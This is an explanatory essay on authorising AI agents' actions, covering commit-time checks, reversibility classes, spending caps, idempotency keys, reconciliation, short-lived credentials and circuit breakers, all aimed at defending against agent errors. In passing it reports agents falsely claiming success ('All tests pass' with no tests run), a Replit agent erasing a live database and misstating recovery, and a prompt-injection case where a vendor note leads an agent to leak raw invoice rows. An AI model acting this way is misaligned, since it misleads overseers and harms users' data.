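| Does the premise match the ticket, now at version 8? | No, it names version 7 | Yes | Yes, from approval 4 |
| Do the claims belong together? | Yes | Yes | No |

A program that checks each fact separately first looks for a live grant for this change and finds approval 3. It then looks for an up-to-date statement of the ticket's version and finds the one that came with approval 4. Both facts are true and neither record is forged, so the program lets the change through, although no live approval covers ticket 42 as it now stands.

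The careless program puts two logical quantifiers in the wrong order. It checks that each part passes under some justification, but commit-time authorization requires a single justification under which every part passes. Each service therefore signs its claim together with the identifier of the justification it belongs to, so the enforcement point can detect a mixture of two justifications.

How often this happens outside the example is unknown. Santos-Grueiro found it only in cases he constructed, though his collection of published security advisories contains approvals that didn't match the executed action or had gone stale. If the approval itself names the ticket's version, a system can avoid this particular mixture without the extra identifier. The coherence rule matters more when separate services hold the approval and the facts behind it. In an integration with LangChain, the check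 took seven lines of code, and a constructed mixture got through when he removed them.

The service that makes a change must check the approval and write the change in one indivisible step, for instance while it holds a lock on the record. Otherwise, someone can revoke the approval between the check and the write. In tests on three small services, rechecking the resource just before the write stopped 3 of 12 unauthorised changes. A full check in the same step as the write stopped all 12 and still let every authorised change through. This result is partly built in, because the test defined "unauthorised" by the same rule that the full check enforces, but it does show how little a partial recheck catches. The check could not be left to the models, which mostly went ahead when nothing told them that their authority had changed.

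### Passing authority between two services

One indivisible step is easy to arrange when one database holds everything. At the shop, Finance's approvals are in one system and the payments in another, and the payment system cannot lock Finance's records while it sends money. Santos-Grueiro proposes a reservation, a small signed permission that the approval service issues for one effect. It names the original grant, the policy version, the exact effect, the version of the record to change, an expiry time and a single-use number. The receiving service checks the reservation and uses it up in the same step as the change.

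He proves four things about reservations. The original justification was valid when the approval service issued the reservation. The effect that takes place is the one it names, and nobody can use it again. The record is still at the version that the approval assumed. And the reservation cannot be used later than a fixed time after its issue:

time from issue to use ≤ τ + 2ε

Here τ is the reservation's lifetime and ε is the maximum error of either service's clock. Suppose the lifetime is 10 seconds and each clock may be off by up to half a second. If the approval service's clock is half a second fast, the expiry time it records is actually 10.5 seconds away. If the other service's clock is half a second slow, it reaches that time another half-second late. The reservation can then work for up to 11 seconds because the two errors add up.

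If Finance withdraws the approval during those seconds, the payment can still go through, because the payment service checks only the reservation. In one of the paper's tests, a reservation issued at tick 10 with an expiry at tick 12 still worked after the approval was revoked at tick 11, and stopped working at tick 13. The approval service also checks dependencies and paths only when it issues the reservation, so the payment can still go through if the workflow is cancelled during those seconds. Immediate revocation would need a way to revoke the reservation itself, or a way for the two services to commit together.

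A very short lifetime is the obvious remedy, but it requires the work to finish in time. When sixteen workers shared one client program, the typical delay between issue and use was 342 milliseconds, and almost no reservation with a 100-millisecond lifetime succeeded. Giving each worker its own process cut the delay to about 21 milliseconds, and over 95% of reservations then succeeded. A longer lifetime does not help when all sixteen workers try to change the same record, because the first change moves the record to a new version and the other fifteen need fresh approval.

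### What the proofs establish

Santos-Grueiro checked his proofs in Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows. The central result is that, for any sequence of events in which people revoke grants, records change and workflows stop, every change in the resulting log had a complete, valid justification when it took effect. The proofs rest on three main assumptions.

First, the services that issue claims must issue only true ones and must never reuse an identifier. If an approval service attaches approval 3's grant to a statement about version 8, the mixture from the ticket example becomes a valid justification. The two prototypes for separate services do not fully meet this condition. In one, the stated version comes from what the agent observed instead of from the approval record.

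Second, the policy must be complete. If refunds should depend on a fraud check but the policy omits it, the system will approve refunds without one, and the proof will still hold.

Third, mediation must be complete, so that no change can get around the enforcement point.

The proofs describe a model, and nobody has proved that the running code matches it or that the system recovers properly from a crash. Kodathala and colleagues' proofs have similar limits. The researchers used Tamarin, a tool for verifying security protocols, to prove that each approval is bound to one effect and works only once, under three stated hypotheses. When they dropped a hypothesis, the corresponding attack became possible again.

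Experiments in *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (Shu, 2026) show that incomplete policies let invalid actions through. Shu took 10,302 actions agents had proposed in a standard test suite and changed the circumstances of many of them after approval, so that 4,403 should no longer go ahead. All 4,403 went through when the system checked only at the time of approval. Later rechecking only that the action was the same let 61% through, and rechecking only the authority and related conditions let 39% through. Rechecking both stopped all of them and let all 5,899 valid actions proceed.

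The same system did worse on attacks that someone else had designed. It let through 25% of the 2,560 attacks in a suite built for a rival system, CONTINUITY, because many of them exploited facts it did not track, such as where a piece of data came from. CONTINUITY let through none, and Shu's reimplementation of another commit-time check let through 45%. Santos-Grueiro objects that this reimplementation used a different policy from his own. When he ran CONTINUITY on his test cases, it applied a permit for version 7 of a ticket to version 8. Each system does well on the facts its designer thought of, so a perfect score on the designer's own tests is weak evidence of how a system will perform in a new deployment.

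Some of the missing facts concern the agent's earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Hostile text in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved, the tool is permitted, and the file sent is exactly the one in the request, so an approver who sees only that request has no reason to refuse it.

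Their remedy is to track each file's ancestry. When the agent writes a new file, the system records every input the agent used as a possible source, so report.csv counts as a descendant of the raw rows. If part of the history is missing, the system reports "unknown" rather than treating the action as safe. In a test the monitor caught 89% of 120 violations, but some of these were plain from the request alone, so the figure does not measure how well it finds violations that the request alone does not reveal. Commit-time authorization could use this information, but only if the policy lists a file's origins among the premises.

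### When the receipt survives and the effect never happened

All of this concerns permission to act, which a system can record even if the action never takes place. Wang separates three moments: approval, when someone signs a pass for an exact action; admission, when a local gate checks the pass and marks its number as used; and execution, when the outside service does the work. ZeroGate records admission in one indivisible database step, but that step cannot include a change on the outside service's computers.

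Wang's guarantee covers admission only, so a properly admitted action may still fail to happen. If the gate admits an action, a full review at that instant would also have approved it, provided that the original approval was sound, the gate's facts are current, the software sends exactly the request it checked, and all admissions share one record of used numbers. Without that shared record, two gates could each accept a copy of the same approval.

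One experiment stopped the program just after admission, before it sent its request to store a file. The receipt and the record that the pass had been used both survived, but the storage service had no record of a file. When the program tried to gain admission again, the gate correctly refused, because the retry looked like an attempt to use the pass twice. The experimenters recovered by resending the saved original request. This worked because the pass was still within its five-minute validity and the storage service could recognise a repeated request. ZeroGate has no procedure for recovering after the pass expires.

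At the shop, the same crash would leave a receipt for a $400 refund and a customer who never got her money. Alternatively, the payment company might send the refund but its confirmation might get lost. An employee who then approved a new refund would pay her twice. The shop's records look the same in both cases, and only the payment company's records can show which happened. Wang suggests that an operator's screen show "admitted", "outcome pending" and "effect verified" as separate states.

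## When reversible, bounded, observable and reconcilable effects justify autonomy

With a standing rule, Finance doesn't have to approve every $40 kettle. Whether such a rule is justified depends largely on what the shop can do about a mistake.

People can easily claim that an external effect is reversible, bounded, observable or reconcilable when it is not. An effect is reversible if someone has the power to restore the earlier state in full. It is bounded if a limit set in advance, which the agent cannot change, restricts its amount, number, targets or duration. It is observable if someone other than the agent will notice it soon enough to act. It is reconcilable if the shop can compare what it authorised with what the outside service recorded, and resolve every difference.

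### Reversible effects

When the shop can restore the earlier state, a mistake costs only the repair and whatever happened in the meantime. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration:

1. There is a full record of the earlier state, from a version history or a copy made before the action.
2. Whoever undoes the action already has the authority to write that state back, without anyone else's help.
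3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An undo command may meet only some of these conditions. If an agent changes a shop's prices by mistake, a log may show every old price, but the agent may lack permission to restore them. If customers have already ordered at the wrong price, restoring the price list does not cancel their orders.

Waghmare and Sufi sort tool calls into five classes, each with a suggested policy.

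| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Reading rows from a database | Act |
| R1, restorable | Writing back the recorded earlier state | Saving edits in Git, a program that keeps old versions of files | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A further action at a known, limited cost | Creating a database table, which can leave a trace after its removal | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
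| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Closing a browser tab that may hold unsaved text | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery exists | Sending private data to an outsider | Never act autonomously |

Any tool without a label counts as R4. The registry covers 536 tools, of which 203 have some effect, and 115 of those 203 are in R4. So most of the tools that change anything would need explicit authorisation under this policy.

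The labels are uncertain. Waghmare and Sufi drafted them with AI assistance, and one of them reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Only 75 of the 148 ratings matched the draft labels, and 67 were stricter. Many differences came from assumptions about who could carry out the recovery and whether outsiders might have seen the change. Tools on the Model Context Protocol can also carry "read-only" or "destructive" hints, but these cannot express compensation. For 20 tools, relying on the hints would have skipped an approval that the registry's labels required. An organization should therefore test on its own systems whether an action labeled "reversible" can be undone, and whether undoing it would erase a colleague's later work.

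Designers can also make an effect more reversible. They can have the system copy a private file before the agent edits it, and withhold the edit if the copy fails. For official records, *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) describes write staging, in which the agent writes to a draft and the authoritative record stays unchanged until someone promotes the draft. Staging delays the commit point, but it helps only if someone looks at the draft before promoting it.

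### Compensation and disclosure

Many effects that cannot be undone can still be offset by a second action. In *Sagas*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) developed this idea for database transactions that ran so long they delayed shorter ones. They proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, called a saga, and letting other work run in between. The database system guarantees that either every step completes or compensating transactions amend the part that has already run.

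At the shop, an agent might exchange a broken espresso machine for a more expensive model. It reserves the new machine, charges the customer the $30 difference and books a courier. If no courier will take the job, it runs the compensating steps in reverse order, refunding the $30 and then releasing the machine. But the customer has still seen an unexpected charge, and someone else may have found the machine out of stock and bought one elsewhere.

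Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, prove that once an agent has taken a compensable action that conflicts with what the user now wants, no planning method can avoid the cost of compensation. The proof follows almost directly from their definitions. In practice, it means that a better model cannot remove this cost once the action has been taken, but a better tool or a different order of steps can avoid it. For example, the shop could book the courier first and charge the card last.

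Nobody can undo a disclosure. If the agent emails one customer's address to another, the shop can delete its own copy and apologise, but the recipient still knows the address. This is why the two taxonomies disagree about email. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable because the sender can send a correction, while Waghmare and Sufi call any intended delivery of content to outsiders irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message. Waghmare and Sufi's class is too strict for some messages, since a correction does repair a wrong delivery date. Applied literally, it would stop a support agent from answering customers at all. The shop has to control disclosure beforehand, for instance by letting the agent read only the signed-in customer's orders.

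### Bounded effects

A cap limits the loss however often the agent is wrong. If the enforcement point allows at most N refunds a day and at most A dollars for each, then

worst direct loss in a day ≤ N × A

If the agent can issue at most 10 refunds a day of up to $50 each, the shop can lose at most $500 a day. This limit does not depend on the agent's error rate, and it holds even if an attacker controls the agent completely.

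A limit on each action gives no such guarantee by itself, because small actions add up. In an example from *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026), three $90 purchases each stay within a $100 limit per purchase but together exceed a $250 daily limit.

Permitted actions can also add up to excessive exposure across agents. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) describes a company with fifty purchasing agents, each allowed to order up to $50,000 of stock, and a tolerance of $250,000 of total exposure per day. A single price alert prompts all fifty to buy. Each order is within its agent's limit, but together they exceed the company's limit by a factor of 2.4. A compromised tool could also split one large order into many smaller ones that are each within the limit.

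The remedy is a budget shared by all agents. The enforcement point must check the balance and deduct the amount in one indivisible step, or two agents could both spend the last $50. The budget must also apply to the right unit. For example, a limit of one refund per chat still allows ten refunds to a customer who can open ten chats.

Small payments can also serve as tests. *Authorizing AI Agents on Payment Rails That Don't Forgive*, a practitioner's essay by fintechpov, describes an agent that sends digital currency to the right address on the wrong blockchain, where the recipient cannot reach it. The amount, the address and a simulation of the transfer all pass inspection. The essay recommends sending a tiny sum first and waiting for the recipient to confirm receipt through a separate, trusted channel. This test works only if the small payment would fail in the same way as the large one.

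Caps on spending or on the number of actions do not prevent every kind of harm. For example, an agent limited to one email a day can still attach the whole customer list to it.

### Observable effects

Delay multiplies the loss from a repeated mistake. If an agent issues n wrong refunds an hour, each costing L, and people take D hours to notice and S hours to stop it, the total is

n × L × (D + S)

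A fault that issues 20 wrong $40 refunds an hour costs at most $800 if someone stops it within an hour, but $48,000 if it runs from nine on Friday evening until nine on Monday morning. Delay also makes each mistake harder to repair, because recipients spend the money and colleagues base further work on the wrong records.

An effect counts as observable only if the evidence for it comes from outside the agent. UT Austin's lecture teaches that "the agent's own report is not evidence", and several studies support this. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested agents on simulated business services with injected faults. In 90% of the runs where an agent duplicated an effect, it reported the task as completed.

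An agent can give a false report without intending to deceive. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes an agent that submitted a product return, received a forged success message and declared the task finished without checking the order. Four of the six text-based agents declared 99–100% of these altered runs complete, and 54–85% of those runs had failed. The researchers designed the tasks to be difficult, so these are not failure rates for ordinary work.

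Agents also make false reports in real work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares agents' claims with session logs. One agent reported "All tests pass" when its log showed only searches through the test files. Another said it had sent its changes to a shared server, but the log contained no such command. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), inaccurate self-reports made up about 23% of the misaligned episodes that Tang and colleagues found in 20,574 coding sessions. Agents' reports can also be too pessimistic. In July 2025 an agent on the coding platform Replit erased a live database and told its user that rollback was impossible, but a restore worked.

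A complete log is still not enough if nobody reads it in time. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public papers and documents about agent systems. Of these, 37 clearly showed monitoring records, but only 2 clearly showed a means of recovery, and only 1 a way for people to contest an action. The systems may have controls that their documentation leaves out, but a shop that buys an agent because of its activity log should find out who will watch that log and what that person can stop.

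### Unknown outcomes and idempotency keys

When the payment service does not answer a refund request in time, the confirmation may have got lost, the request may have got lost on the way, or the request may still be waiting in a queue. Trying again is right only if the request itself got lost.

Looking up the refund before trying again helps, but Li proves that checking alone cannot always prevent duplicates. An agent might look for the refund and, if it finds none, send it again within an hour. This works if the first request was lost. But if that request is stuck in a queue for two hours, the agent also finds no refund and sends another, so the customer receives two once the first request goes through. Waiting longer doesn't solve the problem, because the delay could be longer still. The agent can be sure only if the service guarantees a maximum delay.

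An idempotency key lets the receiving service recognize a retry. The key identifies one intended effect, and the caller sends it with the first attempt and every retry. A service that has already seen the key returns the earlier result without acting again. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* explains that Stripe also compares the details of the two requests and returns an error if they differ. Under the older version of its API, Stripe may delete a key once it is 24 hours old. Reusing a deleted key would create a new refund, so an agent retrying the next day needs to check first whether the original refund went through.

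In Li's tests, offering keys on every action that changed something cut the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key after a delayed request produced a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first attempt without a key or changed the key when they retried.

Models don't always choose the right key. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and an invalid one after a timeout. It reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the invalid one an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called the invalid one a "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models chose correctly every time. It is safer for ordinary software to create the key, save it before the first attempt and attach it to every retry.

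How the software makes the key also matters. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes it from the agent's identity, the action's type and content, and a block of time. A retry in the next block would then get a new key and could repeat the payment. Two genuine refunds with identical details in the same block would share a key, so the customer would receive only one. Tying the key to the recorded approval avoids both problems.

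### Reconciling 100 refunds

Keys prevent duplicate retries, but they don't reveal a refund that never arrived or one that nobody authorised. The shop can find these only by comparing its own records with the payment company's. Suppose the shop authorised 100 refunds of $40 and the payment company recorded the same number at the same amount. Both totals are $4,000, but matching the refunds one by one could show that one authorised refund is missing and one recorded refund was never authorised.

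| Refunds | Shop authorised | Payment company recorded | What the shop should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97 | 97 | 97 | Nothing |
| 2 missing | 2 | 0 | Check whether they are pending, then retry with the original keys |
| 1 duplicated | 1 | 2 | Recover the second payment and find out why the key failed |
| 1 unauthorised | 0 | 1 | Suspend the credential and find out who used it |
| Total | 100 | 100 | |

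Four entries are wrong, but the errors cancel exactly, so a shop that compares only totals would miss them. Two customers are waiting for money, one has been paid twice, and a fourth person received $40 that nobody approved.

Reconciliation also fails if both lists come from the agent, or if the shop finds differences and doesn't resolve them. Even when it works, it shows only whether the effects matched the authorisations. If Finance believed the customer whose espresso machine actually worked and approved her refund, the two records would still match.

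### A rule for asking

These properties change the earlier sum for what a checker saves, p × (1 − m) × L, where p is the chance that an action is wrong and m the share of errors that the reviewer misses. That sum assumed that a wrong action costs the whole of L. If the shop can recover a share r of L by spending k, a wrong action costs (1 − r)L + k instead. Approval therefore pays when the saving exceeds c, the cost of a review:

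(1 − m) × p[(1 − r)L + k] > c

Suppose an agent makes errors in 1% of its actions and a reviewer catches 80% of them. If a shop can recover 95% of a wrong $200 refund by spending $5, reviewing the refund is worth 0.8 × 0.01 × ($10 + $5) = $0.12. Reviewing an irrecoverable $20,000 transfer is worth 0.8 × 0.01 × $20,000 = $160. Almost any human review costs more than 12 cents, but $160 is enough to pay for a careful one.

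The rule also gives the amount above which the shop should require approval. If a review costs $2 and nothing is recoverable, approval is worthwhile for any action that could lose more than $250. If the shop can recover 95% at a cost of $5, the threshold rises to $4,900. Bounds lower L and quick detection raises r, so both let more actions proceed without approval. The cost c should include the delay and any correct refunds that the reviewer wrongly refuses.

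When a task has many steps, it also matters where review happens. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) adds up the work of review over a whole workflow, weighting each kind of decision by how often a case reaches it. Checking a step that the agent repeats five times takes five times as much work as doing the same check once at the end, but an irreversible step has to be checked before the agent takes it.

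### Where the rule fails

The shop rarely knows p. An agent that gets 1% of refunds wrong has about a 5% chance of handling 300 in a row without a mistake, so a clean record of that length is consistent with an error rate near 1%. The record is even weaker evidence of how the agent would handle an attack if nobody has tried one yet.

People may not agree on which actions are risky. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers labelled 125 agent actions with a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The paper also treats attention as a limited resource, because each request for approval tires the reviewer. The miss rate m therefore depends on how many actions the shop sends for review, and a shop that applies the rule to each action separately may overload its reviewer. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting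 a maximum workload for each reviewer and, when it is exceeded, slowing the system down, pausing low-priority agents or bringing in more reviewers.

An agent's errors may also occur together. According to fintechpov, budgeting for losses, as companies do for card fraud, works when the losses are spread over many independent events, but an agent can copy one wrong address into every later payment. Even if the average loss per payment is the same, a thousand simultaneous errors are much harder to absorb.

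Another weakness is that L usually measures the loss to the agent's operator. Shi and DiFranzo give the example of a booking agent that cancels another passenger's travel. That passenger did not choose to delegate anything and may have no way to find out what happened or have it corrected. If the operator leaves her loss out of L, the rule will lead to too little review. Including her loss in L only partly solves the problem, because she still has no say in the decision.

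Averages are also a poor guide to rare disasters. If an action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $50 million loss, the same review is worth only $40, and the rule would reject a review that costs $100. That might suit a very large company, but one such loss would bankrupt the shop. The shop also couldn't verify such a small probability from its own records. For such actions it needs a hard cap or a mandatory approval, even when the rule would reject a review. UT Austin's lecture requires two people, or an emergency procedure with extra checks, before an agent deletes data or replaces a master key.

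### Tier schemes and action envelopes

Few organisations will calculate the rule for every action, so most guidance sorts actions into tiers. The schemes agree on the extremes, letting an agent read files freely but not destroy data on its own. They differ on ordinary actions such as sending an email.

| Scheme | How it treats an email | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Waghmare and Sufi | Irreversible if it goes to an outsider | The agent may not send it on its own authority |
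| UT Austin | External and consequential | A person approves the exact message |
| Zhai and colleagues | Compensable by a correction | The correction has a cost, but the scheme sets no approval rule |
| Safin and Balta | Reversible, in one public-sector example | The agent sends it when confidence is high |

In Safin and Balta's example, the system emails incoming documents to the responsible department, whose staff can spot a misdirected one. The designers dropped the approval step once accuracy had improved, and the system now sends only low-confidence cases to an expert. Differences in recipient and content explain most of the disagreement over whether email needs approval, so a single tier for all email is too coarse.

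Ghanem uses five criteria for security work: how severe the harm could be, whether anyone can undo it, how urgent the decision is, whether an independent checker exists, and whether an adversary can influence the inputs. He allows full autonomy only when severity and adversarial influence are low, undo is fast and automatic, and a reliable independent check exists. The refund agent fails this test because customers write its inputs. Under a strict reading of his table, even a $40 refund would go to a person, since recovering the money is neither fast nor automatic. The cost rule would not require this, though Ghanem leaves the exact thresholds to each organisation.

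For actions too fast to review, he proposes that an accountable person set limits in advance. These limits form an action envelope, and the actions in it must be reversible on a timescale the organisation can tolerate. The agent works freely inside the envelope, and people audit a sample afterwards. Anything outside it waits for approval or is unavailable. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) similarly lets routine work continue within a declared envelope and reserves review for cases where human judgement could change the outcome.

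The shop's envelope might permit refunds of up to $50 to the original card, with one refund per order, one key per refund and a daily limit of $500. At nine each morning, Finance reconciles the previous day's refunds and inspects a sample. If a fault begins just after midnight on Monday and Finance catches it on Tuesday morning, the shop loses at most $1,000, or $500 for each day. The finance director can decide whether that loss is acceptable without knowing the agent's error rate.

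Governments have begun to recommend a similar approach. Singapore's digital ministry has published guidance for companies that use agents (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the guidance treats the scope and reversibility of an agent's actions as risk factors and recommends that organisations define checkpoints for human approval. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that organisations can relax approval requirements as agents demonstrate reliability.

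An agent's good record supports wider limits on its autonomy only for similar actions. A thousand correct $40 refunds are weak evidence that it will handle $4,000 refunds correctly, because larger refunds attract more determined fraud. Replacing the agent's model also makes its old record less relevant. Ghanem therefore reserves every change to the limits for the accountable person, however well the agent has performed.

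## Short-lived credentials and circuit breakers

A limit of ten refunds a day is too tight for a busy shop. If the finance director raises it to 300, at up to $50 each, the largest possible direct loss per day rises from $500 to $15,000. An agent that malfunctions at midnight could reach that total long before Finance opens the records at nine. Short-lived credentials and circuit breakers can stop it sooner. A short-lived credential is a key or token that stops working after minutes or hours unless a service reissues it. A circuit breaker automatically stops a class of actions when a measurement crosses a limit.

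### How an agent gets a narrow token

Most of the machinery for short-lived credentials is older than AI agents. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, explain how to apply it to them. They work at companies including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta, and wrote the document as a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. They treat an agent as a workload, the industry's term for a running program that needs its own identity. For the refund agent, the procedure would go roughly like this:

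1. When the agent starts, an identity service checks its software, its configuration and the machine it runs on. If all is well, the service issues a credential that names this agent and soon expires.
2. The software around the model presents that credential to an authorisation server, which returns an OAuth access token.
3. The authorisation server narrows the token to the job. It might work only at the payment service, and only for reading charges and creating refunds.
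4. The payment service checks the token on every request and refuses anything outside those limits.
5. Before the credential expires, the software asks for a new one, and the identity service repeats its checks.

As in Anthropic's vault design, the language model must never see any of these credentials.

Kasselman and colleagues call fixed API keys an "antipattern" for agents. Such keys usually last a long time, are awkward to replace and work for anyone who holds them. The shop's restricted Stripe key has these weaknesses even though its permissions are narrow. If the payment service accepts only fixed keys, the shop can keep the key in a proxy, out of the agent's reach, and have the agent present a short-lived token to the proxy.

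The narrowing in step 3 follows *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025), which recommends limiting each token to particular services, resources and actions. A service can then exchange that token for a narrower transaction token, which covers one transaction with fixed details, much like the single-use reservations described earlier. Someone who finds the transaction token in a log cannot raise the amount or use the token for a different transaction.

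Someone still has to decide what the job requires. Kasselman and colleagues leave open how an instruction such as "clear the refund queue" becomes a list of permissions, and a misreading at that step could give the agent too much access. An IETF working group has adopted their draft, which now continues under a new name, but it isn't a standard.

### Spending mandates

Payment companies have begun to put spending limits into the token itself. Suppose the shop has a second agent that buys packaging. Under the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), the shop can sign an open mandate, which sets constraints such as a budget and permitted payment methods. A closed mandate authorises one amount for one finished checkout.

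In AP2, a person who is present sees and approves the closed mandate. If nobody is present, the agent assembles and approves it within the constraints of the open mandate. The companies that verify the payment receive a closed mandate either way, so its existence alone does not show that a person saw the price, and someone has to compare it with the open mandate. According to the company Eco, an open mandate can also limit the payees, the dates and how often the agent may buy, and the protocol recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish.

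Other schemes set similar limits. The payment token in OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* works once, up to a maximum amount and until a set time. The sample request in the Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* also names the merchant and the checkout session. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reports that sellers can limit Stripe's version of these tokens by time or amount and revoke them at any time.

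A mandate for $80 of boxes from one supplier, valid until Friday, limits the loss to $80, but it can't prevent the agent from buying the wrong boxes.

### Why renewal needs its own check

A five-minute token gives a thief much less time to use it than a one-hour token does. Short expiry protects far less against a misdirected agent, because the agent can request a new token through the normal process. If the issuer grants every request, the agent keeps its access for as long as it would with a permanent key.

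OAuth often handles renewal with a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that the software exchanges for new access tokens. Lodderstedt and colleagues warn that refresh tokens attract attackers because each one represents the full scope of access the owner granted. If a five-minute access token is stored next to a three-month refresh token, an attacker who steals both could keep access for up to three months.

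One recommended defence is rotation, in which the server replaces the refresh token at every use. If a thief and the real agent both use the same token, the second use is invalid. This indicates that the token was copied, so the server revokes the current one. Another recommended defence is to make refresh tokens expire after a period of inactivity. Neither defence stops the misdirected refund agent, because it holds its token legitimately and uses it often.

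The checks in Kasselman and colleagues' procedure have a similar gap. They can show that the agent runs approved software on the right machine with the right settings, but prompt injection changes none of those things. An agent that has just accepted a false claim about Dana's approval would pass every check and get its new credential.

Renewal therefore has to depend on evidence that the agent cannot edit and that would look different if the agent had made a mistake. The issuer could check how many refunds the payment company has recorded since the last token, whether reconciliation has found a discrepancy, and whether Finance has paused the agent. Kasselman and colleagues say that riskier deployments may require several independent signals before renewal. They also describe how one system can notify others of a change in risk so that each can reduce the agent's access.

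Five-minute tokens would need 288 renewals a day, and nobody in Finance will approve that many. A more workable arrangement is for a person to open a session each afternoon for that night's queue, with an end time and a total budget. The issuer then renews tokens automatically, but only during the session and while the outside evidence looks normal.

### How a circuit breaker works

The term "circuit breaker" and the confusing labels for its states come from electrical wiring, where current flows through a closed breaker and stops at an open one.

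| State | What happens to refunds | What changes the state |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | They go through, and the breaker counts them | The tenth refund within ten minutes opens the breaker |
| Open | The breaker refuses them all | A named person finds the cause and starts a trial |
| Half-open | A few go through, and a person checks each one | A clean trial closes the breaker, and a bad refund reopens it |

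A cap of ten refunds blocks the eleventh and resets at the next period. A circuit breaker that trips at the tenth refund stops the whole class of actions until someone has investigated, because reaching that number may mean something is wrong.

Programmers already use circuit breakers to protect software from a failing service. The usual breaker blocks requests after too many errors or time-outs, waits a while, then lets one request through as a test. For an agent that issues refunds, the breaker also has to count refunds or dollars, because the payment service processes a wrong refund without an error. A successful test refund shows only that the payment service is working, so a person has to judge whether the customer was owed the money.

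The usual automatic reset is also unsuitable. An overloaded server may recover within an hour, but a misleading document will still be in the agent's input. If the shop's breaker reset itself every hour, a persistent fault could cost $500 an hour, or $12,000 a day. Only an accountable person should be able to reset the breaker, and the agent should have no tool, file or message channel that can trigger a reset.

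The half-open state can include intermediate levels of authority as well as a trial of a few refunds. In Shajari's design, authority shrinks when the evidence for it weakens and recovers when new evidence arrives. During a market disruption, a trading agent might go from trading freely to trading within smaller limits, then to needing approval, or to only making recommendations. The refund agent could keep preparing refunds for Finance to approve while its own authority is suspended. Shajari tested the idea only on a simulated broker.

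### Working out the exposure

Suppose hostile text misdirects the agent and it starts issuing two $50 refunds a minute. An employee notices after 10 minutes and blocks further renewals, but nobody can revoke the token the agent already holds.

| Control | How long the fault runs | Wrong refunds | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A one-hour token, issued as the fault begins | 60 minutes | 120 | $6,000 |
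| Five-minute tokens, with renewal blocked after 10 minutes | Up to 15 minutes | 30 | $1,500 |
| A breaker that trips at 10 refunds | 5 minutes | 10 | $500 |
| Five-minute tokens that always renew, with nobody watching | 150 minutes, until the daily limit | 300 | $15,000 |

The second row allows 15 minutes because the agent may renew its token just before the employee acts. In general,

loss ≤ rate × (D + τ)

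where D is the time until someone blocks renewal and τ is the life of one token. The same bad timing would push the one-hour token's loss to $7,000.

The formula also shows when shortening a token's lifetime stops helping much. Cutting it from five minutes to one would save at most another $400, while noticing the fault five minutes sooner would save $500. The circuit breaker works better than either change because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing the fault.

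The $500 figure holds only if the breaker sits at the enforcement point and counts each refund before it goes out. A breaker that reads a log updated once a minute lets through another two refunds for each minute of delay.

### Trading halts and Knight Capital

Stock markets have used circuit breakers for decades. In the United States, trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, and again at 13%, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. Individual shares have their own breaker, which sets a permitted band around the average price over the previous five minutes. If the price reaches the edge of the band and stays there for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. These breakers reset on a timer, which suits their purpose of giving people time to think.

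Knight Capital, a firm that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, had no such stop on its order router when the router failed on 1 August 2012. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. Old code on that server no longer detected when an order had been filled, so it kept buying and selling. In 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

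Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected that limit to the system sending the orders. The unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion, growing by an average of nearly $2.5 million a second. At that pace, an automatic stop at the account's limit would have tripped within about a second.

Instead, the firm relied on people. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen did not show the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. When the SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, it noted that an internal system had also sent 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. While staff searched for the cause, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old code there too and made the problem worse.

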